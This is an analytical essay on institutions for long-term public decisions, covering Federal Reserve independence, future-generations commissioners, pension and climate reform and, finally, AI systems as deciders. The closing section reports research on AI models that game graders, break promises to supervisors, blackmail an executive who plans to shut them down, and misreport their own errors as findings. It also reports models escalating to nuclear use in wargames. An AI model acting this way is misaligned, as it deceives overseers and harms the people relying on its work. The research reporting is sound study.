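The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has unusually strong legal protection. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause" (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). No president had fired a governor before Donald Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook in August 2025 (Rugaber, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). Trump, who wanted much lower interest rates, accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her.

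Trump also pressured the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation over Powell's testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the department dropped the case in April 2026. Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, replaced Powell as chair in May.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 on 29 June 2026 that Cook could keep her job while her lawsuit continued. On the same day it held that presidents can fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, even where Congress had required a reason. The second ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). A US nuclear regulator that kept a company waiting for years, as Finland's STUK did, would now have much less protection from a president who wanted a faster decision.

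Chief Justice John Roberts set the Fed apart by citing a national tradition of "central banking protected from political interference" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office*, 2026). The court also stressed that the Fed must appear independent. This fits Kydland and Prescott's argument, because people who think the president controls interest rates will expect more inflation even before rates change.

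The ruling gives Cook only limited protection. The president must give a governor notice and a hearing, according to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). But the court declined to define "cause", as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* reports, and a footnote left Trump free to try again. In October the White House set up a three-member committee to hear the case against Cook. One member is Trump's chief economic adviser, and the other two also owe their posts to him. Cook refused to attend, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing has been moved to 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms*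 (2026).

So far the pressure has not produced the rate cuts Trump wants. The Fed's rate-setting committee voted 12–0 against a cut in June, as Kuttner (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*. In July Warsh promised to keep the Fed independent and bring inflation down, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026). But in August Vogel (2026) reported in *Wird Kevin Warsh zur "Sockenpuppe" von Donald Trump?* that Warsh was apparently holding repeated private talks with Trump. And if Trump replaces Cook, his appointees will have a majority on the board.

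### Three offices for people not yet born

Israel, Hungary and Wales each appointed an official to defend the interests of future generations, but gave them very different powers.

| Office | Main powers | Decision it may have changed | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2001 | Demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to do so | Hard to establish | No successor after 2006 |
| Hungary, 2008 | Investigate complaints, go to court and seek a halt to environmental damage | Radar station near Pécs | Became a deputy's post in 2012 |
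| Wales, 2015 Act | Advise, review public bodies and publish recommendations | Motorway near Newport | Still in office |

Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, worked inside the Knesset, the country's parliament. He had no formal veto, but he could delay a bill by asking for time to study it, and a delay can seriously harm a government trying to pass a budget. Members complained that the office interfered in their work and cost too much. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it later repealed the law. The fullest account of what he achieved comes from Shoham himself and a colleague, so his influence is hard to judge.

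Hungary's first commissioner for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, handled more than 200 cases a year, according to Emerging Europe's *Who speaks for tomorrow?*. In one case, he and many residents objected to a military radar station planned for a protected hill above Pécs, and the Supreme Court cancelled the permit in 2010. That year the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution. In 2012 the party merged the separate ombudsmen into one office, and the commissioner became a deputy with far less power to act alone.

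The deputy has still had some influence. In 2018 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a bill that would have let people dig wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The president had referred the bill to the court, and the deputy had warned of the danger to groundwater. The judges relied on a clause protecting natural resources for future generations, which the same government that demoted the guardian had put in the new constitution.

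The Welsh commissioner has much weaker powers. Under the Well-being of Future Generations Act, 56 public bodies must consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can examine how they consider these effects and make recommendations, but the bodies can reject the advice if they publish their reasons.

### What the Welsh Act has changed

The best-known Welsh case is a proposed motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion and crossed protected wetlands. The commissioner at the time, Sophie Howe, opposed it at a public inquiry. The inspector recommended building it, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in 2019, giving its cost and the damage to the wetlands as his reasons. The decision was his, so Emerging Europe overstates Howe's role when it credits her with stopping the motorway, though her objections may have made it easier for him to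 refuse.

Official reviews have found limited changes. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies supported the Act's principles and were changing how they worked, though unevenly. A committee of the Welsh parliament concluded in 2021 that progress had been too slow, partly because the government funded public bodies late and for short periods. By 2025 the Auditor General thought the Act was making a difference but was not producing the system-wide change it was meant to bring.

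The courts have done little to strengthen the Act. A judge who heard a challenge to a school closure called it "vague, general and aspirational". The commissioner now receives about 800 requests for advice a year, which suggests that officials find the office useful, but asking for advice is much easier than committing money. The health service's share of the Welsh government's budget has risen from 34% before 1999 to 49%, and Emerging Europe reports that very little of it goes to preventing illness. An ageing population would have pushed up health spending anyway, but the Act has not made it easy to spend now to save later.

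None of these reviews can show what Welsh public bodies would have done without the Act. Such gaps in the evidence are common. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, surveyed dozens of ways to protect future generations and found that researchers had systematically evaluated very few of them. He found some evidence that advisory bodies had modest influence, and noted that many had not survived.

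### Proposals for stronger institutions

Caney suggests that any reform should work, be morally legitimate, be achievable and be likely to last. The last two can conflict. For example, a constitutional amendment is hard to repeal for the same reason it is hard to pass.

His own proposal has five parts and builds on Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future:

- Each new government publishes a manifesto explaining how it will deal with long-term problems.
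- A parliamentary committee examines every policy for its long-term effects and can question ministers.
- Parliament regularly holds a day of debate on the government's record and plans for the future.
- An independent council, whose members professional associations choose, reports on long-term trends.
- Departments measure their progress towards long-term goals over periods longer than three years.

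Caney's proposal is largely a system of process accountability, and it relies on politicians not wanting to look unprepared. The experiments by Tetlock and colleagues suggest that questioning helps most before people commit themselves. A committee that sees a bill only after ministers have announced it may therefore hear mostly excuses. Examining every policy could also become routine, with the same reassuring paragraph attached to each bill.

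In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill recommend three fairly modest reforms. Governments would set up research institutes on long-term issues and publish a "posterity impact assessment" for any law with significant effects beyond the next few years. They would also convene permanent assemblies of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years and advise on behalf of future generations. The impact assessments could have financial consequences if legislators had to pay an insurance premium to cover the harm they expected a law to cause.

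Their most radical idea is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations, with the power to block laws. Most of its members would be ordinary citizens chosen by lot. Members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out several decades later, so they would have to be young enough to expect to collect them.

The pension scheme cleverly gives a personal stake to people who will leave office long before the results arrive. John and MacAskill also suggest extending it beyond a lifetime. The house of 2060 would set the pensions of members who served in 2030, and the house of 2090 would set the pensions of the 2060 members. Each house would then have a reason to judge its predecessors as its successors would want. But a later house might instead reward members who had shared its politics, and any parliament could change the pension rules in the meantime. John and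 MacAskill call the proposal speculative.

### Who checks the guardian?

People living in 2100 cannot tell their guardian what they want or dismiss one who misrepresents them. A guardian could argue in their name for or against nuclear power, and for paying off public debt or borrowing to build railways. Unelected officials may therefore press their own opinions while claiming to speak for billions of people. Even sincere guardians can guess wrong, as the water officials in Suita may have done when they spoke for the residents of 2050.

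Caney raises this objection against several rival proposals. One would give environmental groups, charities and think tanks a tenth of the vote, but he sees no reason to assume they are less short-sighted than other people. Another would reserve 5% of parliamentary seats for representatives of the future, and he asks why the share should be 5%.

Defenders reply that a guardian who only advises leaves the decision with elected politicians, as in Wales and in most of Caney's plan. They also argue that the randomly chosen citizens John and MacAskill propose would resemble the public more closely than a commissioner does, and would not need campaign money. They add that future people's basic interests are fairly predictable, since they will need clean water and a stable climate whatever their politics. That is a good reason to oppose poisoning a river, but it does not settle how much people should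 pay now to prevent a small risk in 2100.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate power to an independent body only if they can set it a clear goal that the public broadly accepts and can monitor. He also argues that the body should not make major choices about values or about who gains and loses. Keeping inflation near 2% comes close to this test, although interest rates affect savers and borrowers differently. Defending the interests of all future people does not meet it, which is a good reason to give a guardian of future generations the right to demand information and a public reply, but no veto.

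### What protects a body

John and MacAskill take the cases of Israel and Hungary to suggest that strong offices are currently too partisan to survive an election, and that modest ones are less likely to be repealed. The history of purely advisory bodies does not support this very well. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 studies, and 91% of congressional staff in one survey found its reports useful or very useful, but Congress closed it in 1995. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which could only advise and scrutinise, lasted from 2000 to 2011.

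Political control had recently changed in each case. Republicans had just won Congress, and a Conservative-led coalition had replaced Labour in Britain. Fidesz had defeated the Socialists in Hungary, and the party of the Israeli commission's main sponsor lost all its seats in 2006. In Wales, Labour led every government in the commissioner's first ten years. The office may therefore have survived that decade more because Labour stayed in power than because the office's own powers were limited.

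Legal protection is valuable, but it depends on judges and on the size of the government's majority. The Supreme Court struck down the law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, which was much like the one that protects Fed governors. Hungary's ombudsman had a constitutional basis until one party won enough seats to replace the constitution.

Political interference is easier to see when an institution's task is measurable. Statistics offices publish inflation figures every month, so voters can compare them with the central bank's target and ask whether a president's appointees are ignoring it. These figures can also hurt the bank, as they did when US inflation reached 9% in 2022. Nobody publishes a monthly figure for the welfare of people in 2100, so a government can silence their guardian without any published figure getting worse.

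The Fed also has a powerful constituency in investors, who demand higher interest rates on government debt when they expect more inflation. They can do so within hours of a threat to the bank, so a president who interferes can face higher borrowing costs long before the inflation arrives. Boston notes that governments get a warning from bond markets when debt is excessive, but no equivalent warning about many other long-term problems.

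A guardian of future generations could try to build a constituency among people alive now. Finland's Committee for the Future has existed since 1993, through many changes of government. Its members are MPs from several parties, who would lose a platform if parliament closed it. The committee also cannot block anything, so ministers have little reason to try to close it.

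## Which institutional features explain the better decisions?

Finland's Committee for the Future can ask ministers to think ahead, but it cannot make them fund anything. Elected politicians sometimes accept short-term losses for benefits that will arrive after they leave office, and political scientists have tried to explain why.

### Three conditions for paying early

The political scientist Alan Jacobs calls such a decision a "policy investment". Jacobs, in *Governing for the long term* (2011), examined pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States over about a century. As Boston summarises the argument, governments are most likely to invest under three conditions:

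- They have some electoral safety, so that voters angry about the cost are unlikely to remove them.
- They expect the policy to bring long-term returns, and do not expect later politicians to divert the money.
- They have the capacity to impose the cost, because the organised groups that will pay find the deal acceptable.

Petrol taxes offer a simple check on the first condition. *Changing prices in a changing climate* (Finnegan, 2022) found that petrol taxes in rich democracies from 1988 to 2013 were lower where elections were more competitive. *The Political Timing of Tax Policy* (Chang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found that US states were less likely to pass petrol tax rises in election years. It found no evidence that term limits changed this, although a governor who cannot run again might seem to have less to fear.

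Electoral safety makes it easier for politicians to invest for the long term but does not ensure that they will. In the mid-1980s Margaret Thatcher had a huge majority and a divided opposition. Her government proposed to phase out Britain's earnings-related state pension and make everyone save privately instead. The switch would have cost the Treasury £1 billion in its first year and added 3 percentage points to the payroll tax of firms with their own pension schemes. By 2033 it would have saved £26 billion a year. Employers objected to the early cost. The 1986 law instead cut future state pensions, with most of the cuts taking effect after a long delay, and left private saving voluntary.

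Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, explains this by the costs that employers could shift onto others. Suppose employers face a future bill worth 100 in today's money and can prevent it by paying 40 now. Paying the 40 is better than waiting, but having the government cut other people's pensions costs them nothing. They have a reason to pay the 40 only if somebody can block those cuts. In Britain, the future pensioners' allies had no way to block them.

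When the United States' Social Security pension fund was running out of money in 1977, business groups wanted to cut benefits, while President Carter and the unions wanted to draw on taxes that fell more heavily on the rich. Each side had enough allies in Congress to block the other, but neither could accept a bankrupt fund, so they settled for what was then the largest peacetime tax rise in American history. It cost more than 0.4% of national income a year at first. A similar deadlock led to another early tax rise in 1983.

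Both American reforms followed a financial emergency, which might explain them without any theory about vetoes, so Jacobs also studied Canada's reform of the late 1990s. The Canadian fund was in no immediate danger, but actuaries had projected that contributions would have to rise from 5.6% of earnings to 14.2% by 2030. Ontario wanted lower benefits and Quebec wanted higher contributions. Each could block the other, but they agreed to raise contributions early.

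The 1983 projections showed the US Social Security fund lasting until about 2060, but its trustees now expect it to run out in the early 2030s. Jacobs notes a dispute about whether the fund's surpluses simply allowed the government to borrow more for other purposes. Congress has not agreed how to fill the new gap, although power is as widely shared as it was in 1983.

The employers and unions matter most to the skin-in-the-game thesis. The politicians would not bear the results, but they depended on organisations whose members would. This mechanism requires an organised group that expects to still exist when the consequences arrive, and the people who will live near a waste repository in 10,000 years have no such group.

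### Making climate policy bearable

Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, applied Jacobs's conditions to climate policy. He argued that proportional representation, in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes, gives governments more electoral safety because they lose few seats when their vote share falls slightly, and because coalition partners share the blame.

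His other institution is "concertation", regular bargaining between the government and national associations of employers and workers. A government can win industry's support by offering it exemptions, charge households more, and tighten the rules for industry later. Without that bargain, companies have more reason to campaign against the policy and to press for its repeal when their allies return to power.

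Finnegan measured climate policy by how much it changed the price of carbon-based energy:

effect of policy = price users effectively faced − undistorted market price

In a comparison of 18 rich countries between 1995 and 2009, policy raised energy prices by an average of $655 per tonne of oil equivalent in Denmark and $13 in France, and lowered them in the United States, Canada and Australia. Policy generally added more in countries with proportional voting and more concertation, in which governments negotiate policy with organized groups such as employers and unions.

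The link with concertation was about three times as strong when Finnegan compared countries with one another as when he followed the same countries over time. Countries also differ in wealth, trust and much else, so the smaller estimate is more reliable. But it is based only on the nine countries where concertation changed.

The oil crisis of 1973 offers a better test, because it hit every industrial country at once. *The Institutional Sources of Economic Transformation* uses it to compare their energy policies. *Institutions and Climate Change*, a review by Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026), reports the results for fuel taxes. Countries with proportional voting and strong welfare states kept their taxes high, while countries with winner-takes-all voting let them fall by 20 to 40% in real terms over the next decade. These institutions had this effect only where trade unions supported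 the policy or stayed neutral.

Close bargaining can also protect polluters. Matto Mildenberger argues that fossil fuel interests are represented twice, because both employers and unions speak for them. German coal unions helped win €40 billion in support and a closure date as late as 2038. Britain closed its coal power stations much sooner, partly because its coal industry was not represented in this way, according to Campos and colleagues.

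Vetoes, too, can help or harm. In Jacobs's pension cases, every group with a veto would have suffered if nothing changed. A coal company, by contrast, does well if nothing changes, so it will use a veto to block a climate law. Once a law has created jobs, its supporters can use the same veto to save it. In 2012, German states with renewable energy industries used the upper house to block subsidy cuts.

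### Eight features compared

Voting systems are hard to change, but governments can add smaller safeguards to individual decisions. The table covers some of the better decisions in four fields: the Finnish and Swedish repositories, the Canadian and Swedish state pensions, Britain's carbon budgets and the US Federal Reserve. "Mixed" means that a feature is weak or that only some of the cases have it.

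| Feature | Repositories | Pensions | Climate targets | Independent bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money set aside early | Present | Mixed | Absent | Absent |
| Honest measurement | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Separate reviewer able to refuse | Present | Absent | Mixed | Present |
| Consent by exposed people | Present | Mixed | Absent | Absent |
| Hold points | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
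| Published reasons | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Legal force | Present | Present | Mixed | Mixed |
| Automatic adjustment | Mixed | Present | Absent | Absent |

**Money set aside early** makes today's beneficiaries pay and gives later officials something to spend. The best experiment studied individuals rather than institutions. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered some customers of a Philippine bank an account they could not touch until a date or sum they had chosen. Only 28% accepted, but after a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group. A government can undo its own restrictions, however, as Argentina did in 2008 when it took over private pension funds worth more than $20 billion.

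**Honest measurement** makes it harder to hide harm. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and their factories then polluted less. Honest figures can still mislead if officials choose a convenient assumption, as American pension boards do with the discount rate.

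**A separate reviewer** can stop a project that its promoters want too much. The Gujarat experiment is also good evidence here, because the old auditors were separate from the factories but depended on them for work. A slow reviewer can also do harm. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in Pakistan that moved authority from government auditors to the officials who bought supplies. Prices fell by 9% without loss of quality, and the gain was largest where auditors had been delaying approvals.

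**Consent by the people exposed to a risk** lets them demand better terms. Olken (2010) had 49 Indonesian villages choose development projects either at meetings of representatives or by a direct vote. Villagers who voted were much more satisfied, although they chose fairly similar projects. Consent may therefore make a decision last without making it wiser. It is also impossible to obtain when the people most at risk are not yet born.

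**Hold points** bring in someone who has no need to defend the earlier stages. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they recognised more bad loans after their senior managers changed. This is only a correlation, and it concerns new managers rather than formal stops. Hold points also become less effective late in a project, as Finland's probably did.

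**Published reasons** expose weak arguments to criticism. In 1993 the Federal Reserve unexpectedly had to start publishing transcripts of its rate-setting meetings, five years after each meeting. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found that less experienced members then prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. The better preparation seemed to outweigh the conformity, but the conformity suggests that people who must publish their reasons may start to write them for show.

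**Legal force** makes it harder to change course. Italy limited municipal deficits in 1999 and exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 people in 2001. Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016) compared towns on either side of that threshold and found that the exempt ones ran larger deficits and charged lower taxes. The effect was larger where the mayor could seek re-election. Such rules are usually weakened by a later law, as this one was.

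**Automatic adjustment** makes a correction happen unless someone acts to stop it. Thaler and Benartzi (2004) described workers who agreed in advance to save more after each pay rise. Their savings rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months, though they had chosen to join the plan. Politicians can switch off an automatic rule when it hurts. A 1997 American law cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public insurance for older people, whenever spending grew too fast. After one cut in 2002, Congress blocked further cuts 17 times and then repealed the rule.

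### What a handful of cases can prove

Experiments or natural experiments support honest measurement, independent reviewers, published reasons and legal limits. Experiments also support locked funds and local consent, but their subjects were bank customers, villagers and players of games. The evidence for hold points and automatic adjustment comes mostly from comparisons of institutions or from people who volunteered. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test a promise that falls due in 50 years.

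The table cannot fill that gap, because eight features that are each present or absent can combine in 256 ways, and there are only four repository programmes to compare. The Finnish repository has almost every feature, so it does not show which ones were necessary. Honest measurement and published reasons appear in every column, but badly funded American pension plans also publish actuarial reports, so these two features may not explain the better decisions.

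The choice of cases also favours famous ones, because people write much more about a repository that opens or a commissioner's post that parliament abolishes than about small offices that disappear. Boston recalls that later governments closed long-term advisory units in Australia, Britain and New Zealand. A New Zealand unit that handled the prime minister's daily problems survived.

These features are correlated with trust and wealth. Finland, Sweden and Canada are rich and have competent civil services, which may produce both careful decisions and the institutions that seem to explain them. Campos and colleagues describe a study of 169 countries by Limberg, Steinebach and Nyrup (2024), which found that creating a climate ministry reduced emissions by about a tonne of carbon dioxide per person over five years, but only in countries with capable governments. A capable government can also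 pursue a bad aim efficiently, such as expanding coal mining.

Researchers can partly make up for having few cases by checking how each decision came about. Jacobs predicted that organised groups would first try to pass the cost to someone else and would accept an investment only after that failed. If employers or unions had preferred to invest from the start, that would have counted against his theory. The British and American records fit the prediction, which supports the theory more strongly than the outcomes alone would, although Jacobs knew those outcomes when he chose the cases.

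### Pride, public service and legacy

Perhaps the rules matter less than the people who apply them. An engineer may check a weld because they would be ashamed of a bad one, whether or not an inspector is coming. Rasul and Rogger (2018) studied about 4,700 Nigerian government projects and found that completion rates were higher in organisations that gave officials more autonomy and lower where managers relied more on incentives and monitoring. This fits the idea that professionals do better when trusted, although managers may also monitor most closely where work is already going badly.

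Whether professional pride improves decisions depends on what people in the profession admire. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 for each winning toss. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58% of the time, against 52% for the others. Thinking about their profession apparently made some of them less honest. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) did not find this effect among bankers in other regions, so it may reflect the culture of one bank.

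The wish to serve the public also affects behaviour. Bellé (2013) had Italian nurses assemble surgical kits for a former war zone. Nurses who met someone helped by such work did more of it and did it better, especially if they already cared strongly about public service. This method is hard to use for decisions whose beneficiaries will live in the next century.

The kind of person who chooses public service varies between countries. Hanna and Wang (2017) found that Indian students who appeared to cheat in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark. The same job as a reviewer could attract different people in the two countries, which is another reason to doubt that a Nordic institution will work everywhere.

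Civic duty may even explain some of the consent that appears to come from bargaining. In 1993 Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss district whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About 51% said yes. When the interviewers offered each resident a yearly payment as well, support fell to 25%. The researchers argue that the money displaced a sense of duty, though some residents may have seen the offer as a bribe.

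Rules explain a lot about why some institutions decide better, even when the deciders have good motives. Canadian public pension funds, which are bound by stricter rules than American ones, cut their discount rates sharply, while American funds did not. There is no obvious reason to think that the American trustees are less public-spirited than the Canadian ones.

The desire to leave a legacy is the motive best suited to long-term decisions because it gives people a stake in events after their death. In experiments by Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2012), people who had been thinking about death gave more to future recipients than to present ones, reversing the usual preference. In a much larger experiment across 63 countries, by Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), some participants wrote a letter to someone in a future generation. Writing the letter raised support for climate policies by 2.6%,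 but did not make people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

The desire for a legacy can also lead politicians to build things nobody needs. Boston lists "white elephant" infrastructure as evidence that governments sometimes focus too much on the long term. A wish to be remembered may explain a grand bridge, but it explains Finland's repository less well, because the repository will be sealed and out of sight once finished.

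## What changes when the decider is an AI system?

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that institutions trust people with authority partly because those people have something to lose, and that this reason disappears when an AI system takes over. An official may hope for promotion, fear a scandal or want to be remembered well. Today's AI systems have no career or reputation of their own to protect, yet companies and public bodies increasingly let them act as well as advise.

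### Predicting a loss without bearing it

People who hold authority, such as scientists running simulations on a shared supercomputer, know that they could lose their access or their job if they misuse the machine. That knowledge influences their decisions before they make them, though it does not make them honest.

Suppose an AI agent, a system that can use software and take many steps without a person directing each one, has to fix a failed simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening a numerical limit or switching off the check that revealed the fault. Either change would complete the task but hide evidence that the scientists need. A person tempted to do this might worry about getting caught. The agent might predict the damage as well as a person could, but it will not bear any of it. Better prediction could even help it find shortcuts whose harm appears much later.

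Once somebody notices the damage, engineers can retrain the system, limit what it can do or withdraw it. DeBardeleben calls this engineering feedback rather than accountability, because it changes a product instead of threatening the future of whoever made the choice. A court can make the company that deployed the system pay, which gives the company a reason to add safeguards, but the threat of a lawsuit affects the system's choice only through those safeguards. The argument does not assume that people are more reliable than machines or depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

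The contrast between punishment and retraining is a little too sharp, because developers also train a system before anyone uses it, and this can give it a settled tendency to avoid shortcuts. DeBardeleben accepts this but compares such training to a moral upbringing, which no society has relied on alone. Withdrawing a bad system also does part of what Taleb and Sandis want from exposure, since it removes a reckless decider. It may work better than bankruptcy does for bankers, because engineers can correct every copy at once. But they can do so only after the harm comes to light, which may take a century.

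### What the missing stake would have done

The experiments in Nairobi and the record of New England's banks suggest that a decider without a stake does not necessarily reason worse, but may be more willing to gamble and hide losses. The temptation in the simulation example is also to hide a failure, so the human evidence best supports DeBardeleben's worry in cases like that one.

A banker gambles because he keeps some of the winnings, whereas an AI system receives no bonus. The nearest equivalent is the way developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader gives one point whenever a simulation finishes. An honest repair works 60% of the time. Loosening the limit works 95% of the time, but makes half of the finished results worthless, which the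 grader cannot detect:

| Method | Average score | Valid results per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0.60 | 60 |
| Loosened limit | 0.95 | 47 or 48 |

Training would favour the loosened limit because the score, like the fund manager's pay, leaves out other people's losses. A system can therefore learn to take risks with their interests without wanting anything for itself.

### Learning to please the grader

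A model that does what its users want and a model that seeks the grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The study, by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training.

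They then gave each copy of the model different beliefs, training one on thousands of invented documents which said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. The documents described both preferences because a model told only what the grader rewarded might infer that users wanted the same thing.

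In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool. It could then keep the promise or break it to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

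In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late version wrote that OpenAI's leaders regarded any lie as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would only check whether the program worked, described its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and then carried it out.

The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader's wishes in a second test, where it could falsify a report. In 14 tests on harmless matters of programming style, later versions sided with the grader more often on average, although the trend was weak or uncertain in some tests. The researchers checked their method on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users. These results concern unfinished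 versions of one model, so they show what this kind of training can produce, not how the released o3 behaves.

They also complicate the claim that nothing deters a model at the moment of choice. The late version had no career to protect, but believing that its grader valued honesty kept it honest 91% of the time. Expected approval seems able to partly replace a personal stake. But it works much as a known audience did in Tetlock and colleagues' experiments, where people moved towards the opinions they expected their listener to hold. A grader has to score a decision soon after the model makes it, so a model that aims for high scores will learn what pleases the grader at the time.

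### Real situations and tests

A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded may behave differently when it expects no grade. Lynch and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version of the experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

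The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so whatever made some runs look artificial might also have made blackmail less likely. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a model that behaves carefully in a test will do so in ordinary use. Models can also often tell tests from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models records of both. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

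Newer models cause the same difficulty. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 faced an explicit conflict between what a grader wanted and what a user wanted. It concluded that it was being tested and wrote the code the user preferred. The researchers had expected this problem, which is one reason they implanted beliefs through training instead of stating them in the instructions.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

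Raising the stakes for the model itself seems to do little. Meincke and colleagues (2025) promised models tips or threatened them before asking difficult test questions. Neither made much difference to overall accuracy, although the wording changed answers to individual questions unpredictably. This resembles the Nairobi result, but a model has no use for a tip, so it would be surprising if one had helped.

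There is little evidence on the more important question of whether models take more care when other people have more to lose. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers the most dramatic case, in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

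On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew about the accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

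| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The models were good at two parts of a serious decision, examining options and describing uncertainty, but they never accepted a loss now to avoid a worse one later. They were also poor at acting on their own doubts. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear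 attack.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it usually held back and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic attack. But deadlines came with particular storylines, which may explain some of the change. Still, a model tested in calm conditions may behave differently when someone relies on it in an emergency.

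Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. That would fit the skin-in-the-game thesis, since both men could have died in the war they were trying to avoid. Another explanation is that the models learned from Cold War writing to treat small nuclear weapons as usable. The game also encouraged aggression, because it had a winner and some instructions warned that an opportunity might not come again.

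Payne's games had no human players, who would have helped to separate these explanations. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The experts were not in any danger either, so personal exposure cannot explain the whole difference, although people who have learned to fear nuclear war may bring some of that fear to a game.

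### First attempts at ordinary work

Many organisations already ask AI models for research and analysis, though few will ask one about nuclear war. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

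In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models in the experiment, when its own mistake had caused them.

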